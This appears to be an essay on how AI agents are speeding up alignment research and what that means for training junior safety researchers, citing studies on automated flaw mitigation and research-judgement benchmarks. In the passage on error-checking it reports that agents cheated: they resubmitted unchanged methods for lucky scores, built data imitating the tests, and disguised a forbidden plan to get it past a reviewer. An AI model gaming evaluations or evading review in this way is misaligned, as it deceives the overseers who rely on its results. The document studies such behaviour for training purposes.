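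Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If only the software improves faster, it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing stays fixed, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements are made first. The estimate depends heavily on the two inputs mattering equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, an initial rise of three to five times would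 be enough.

A team that can write ten times as many experiments, but can't run ten times as many, has to choose among them more carefully. Research judgement therefore becomes more valuable, for as long as people are better at it than AI systems.

Forecasters disagree about how long that will be. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it evaluated in September, could fully automate AI research.

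Experts' forecasts also change quickly. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her guess much too conservative. The November figure for public models, up to 27 hours, is close to her first guess, though it comes from a harder set of tasks. Forecasts like this change too often for teachers to rewrite a course after each revision.

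### Agents that fix known flaws

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of the work AI agents can already do. Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten flaws out of small open-weight models.

| Flaw | What the model does wrong | Model the agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
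| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
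| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each flaw at once. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the flaw. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, if training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 70%, the method has gained 10 of the missing 40 points and scores 25%. If a method had no effect on one of the tests, its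 overall score was zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

For all ten flaws, the best method also worked on another test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on automated audits of the ten flaws, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

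For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the flaws. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven flaws, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents did not necessarily have better ideas. The researchers could not test and improve theirs, which is why Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per flaw. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, then with about four human ideas and 150 AI ones for each flaw, the best would come from an agent 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven flaws about 80% of the time.

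Being able to make 150 attempts is an advantage. Running five agents for 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost about $130, plus the cost of the processors. A researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200 for one idea. When an attempt takes half an hour, good judgement about what to try saves very little.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea were free to drop it after a fair trial, and the agents in both groups had read the human literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same published approach. In a single comparison, removing the literature survey cut the score from 29% to 21%. The agents may not have needed a researcher's guidance, but they relied on earlier published work.

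### What "well-characterized" leaves out

Researchers had already defined all ten flaws and built tests for them. The invented researcher with the chatbot spent Monday to Thursday building such a test for sycophancy. The agents started at the point where she could have begun training the flaw out.

Agents can't work this way on a flaw that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to test. Other flaws may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. An attempt could then take a week, and 150 attempts would take far too long, so choosing the right thing to try would matter again.

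Automated research may also be convincing but wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research requires judgements that are hard to check, so agents and people could miss the same errors and become confident in a system that is not aligned.

Suppose agents train the chatbot until it abandons only 5 in 100 correct answers when a user wrongly disagrees, down from 20. The user is wrong in every test question, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Suppose the chatbot also now accepts only 60 in 100 valid corrections, down from 90 before the training. The experiment's three ability checks could all miss this drop, so somebody has to think of testing for it.

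AI systems are not yet good at thinking of such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Participants in ARENA's course also found the evaluations week the least finished, so improving it would probably be a better use of a teacher's time than adding another set of coding exercises.

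### Judging research proposals

The ability to choose between projects is harder to measure. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

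The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most others scored near chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their skill at other work did not carry over to this test.

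The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. When researchers first scored proposals that answered the same question, they agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but it made their confidence more informative. Agreement on strongly confident judgements rose from 59% to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

The task was difficult, which may partly explain why agreement was only 53% on a skill that the field prizes. One model wrote all the proposals, and they had already passed several rounds of selection, so they may have differed little in quality. The researchers also had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* reasonably doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

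The reasons for the disagreements are more useful to a teacher than the percentages. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Ordinary teaching can reduce both. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle some of these. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A teacher can get students to state their weights but has no correct weights to compare them with.

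Research judgement seems to be partly teachable. The 77% suggests that experienced researchers share some standards, without which there would be little to teach, but it doesn't show that they got those standards from training. To test whether training helps, a fellowship could give the 92 pairs to its fellows on the first and last days, and to machine learning students with no alignment training on the same days. If the fellows' average rose from 55% to 70% and the students' stayed at 55%, the fellowship would have taught something. But it might only have taught fellows to like what established researchers like. The only way to rule that out is to carry out some of the projects and compare the results.

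The models' low scores may also be temporary. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question better, although they had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points. This flaw is specific, so it might be easy to fix.

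*IdeaTaste* (2026), another test of AI judgement, compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with what human researchers later did. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most for their chances of success. If the same is true in alignment, students should spend less time thinking of topics and more time writing a plan for one and defending it, as MIT's chemical engineers did in the first week of each project.

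### What juniors stop practising

In MATS's interviews with AI safety organisations, managers reported that senior engineers used AI coding tools much more effectively than juniors. Seniors noticed bad designs and told the AI how to improve them. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. MATS reported that the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

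This is awkward for training, because most of today's senior people got there by doing technical work. The interviews don't prove that they had to learn that way. People who were good at spotting bad code may have been more likely to get promoted.

Experienced people can also lose a skill when they stop using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before they had the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. Looking for growths is also very different from choosing experiments, and losing a skill is different from never learning it, which is the risk for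 newcomers. The study is still a reason to be cautious about letting fellows delegate everything to AI from the first day.

### Directing, checking and hands-on work

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. One response is to train newcomers for these human roles, directing AI researchers and checking their work. The experiment gives more support for teaching them to check than to direct, since the human ideas made no difference to the agents' results.

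Checking is also easier to practise. A mentor could plant errors in AI agents' write-ups and reveal them to the fellow an hour later.

The agents in the experiment produced some good material for such an exercise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If a method averages 20 points and its score typically varies by about 3 from run to run, the best of ten runs will average nearly 25, even though the method hasn't improved. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

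A fellow who has never run the same experiment ten times probably won't suspect a lucky score. That justifies doing a few experiments by hand, chosen for what they teach, but not years of routine coding. ARENA's day of building GPT-2 from scratch is a good example, because someone who has built a language model has a better idea of what can go wrong inside a larger one. After exercises like this, fellows could use agents for most of the work and occasionally redo a piece of it themselves.

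### Computing or people

A funder could also pay for computing and AI labour instead of newcomers. The $15,000 that MATS paid each fellow in summer 2026 would keep five agents like those of Chen and colleagues running day and night for a month, not counting the cost of processors. For the ten flaws in the table, the agents would very likely be the better purchase.

AI agents would be a worse purchase for problems that have no tests yet, and more agents would also produce more results for the same few experienced people to check. If models keep improving, $15,000 will buy much better AI labour in a year than it does now, and a person who starts training now could be ready to supervise it by then. This favours paying for people first and computing later, unless the work is too urgent to wait.

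People who expect AI systems to take over the research very soon would pay only for training that is useful within a year or two. Whether this makes sense depends on how long the field will need human researchers. Suppose three months of training produces someone who does one unit of useful research a year, and two years of training produces someone who does one and a half. The table shows each person's total output if the field needs human researchers for two or twelve years from the start of training.

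| Training | People needed for 2 years | People needed for 12 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.75 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Two years | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The two kinds of training break even at five and a half years. A funder who considers the two cases equally likely does slightly better with the longer training, even though it has a 50% chance of producing nothing. But if AI systems take over the research within two years, the work people do before then may be especially valuable. Counting that work double makes the two options roughly equal, and the longer training would also cost more.

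Funders don't have to decide at the start whether to pay for longer training. They could pay for it in instalments, as MATS's extensions already allow, and see how much the AI systems have improved before committing to the next one. The fellows would have done some useful research in the meantime.
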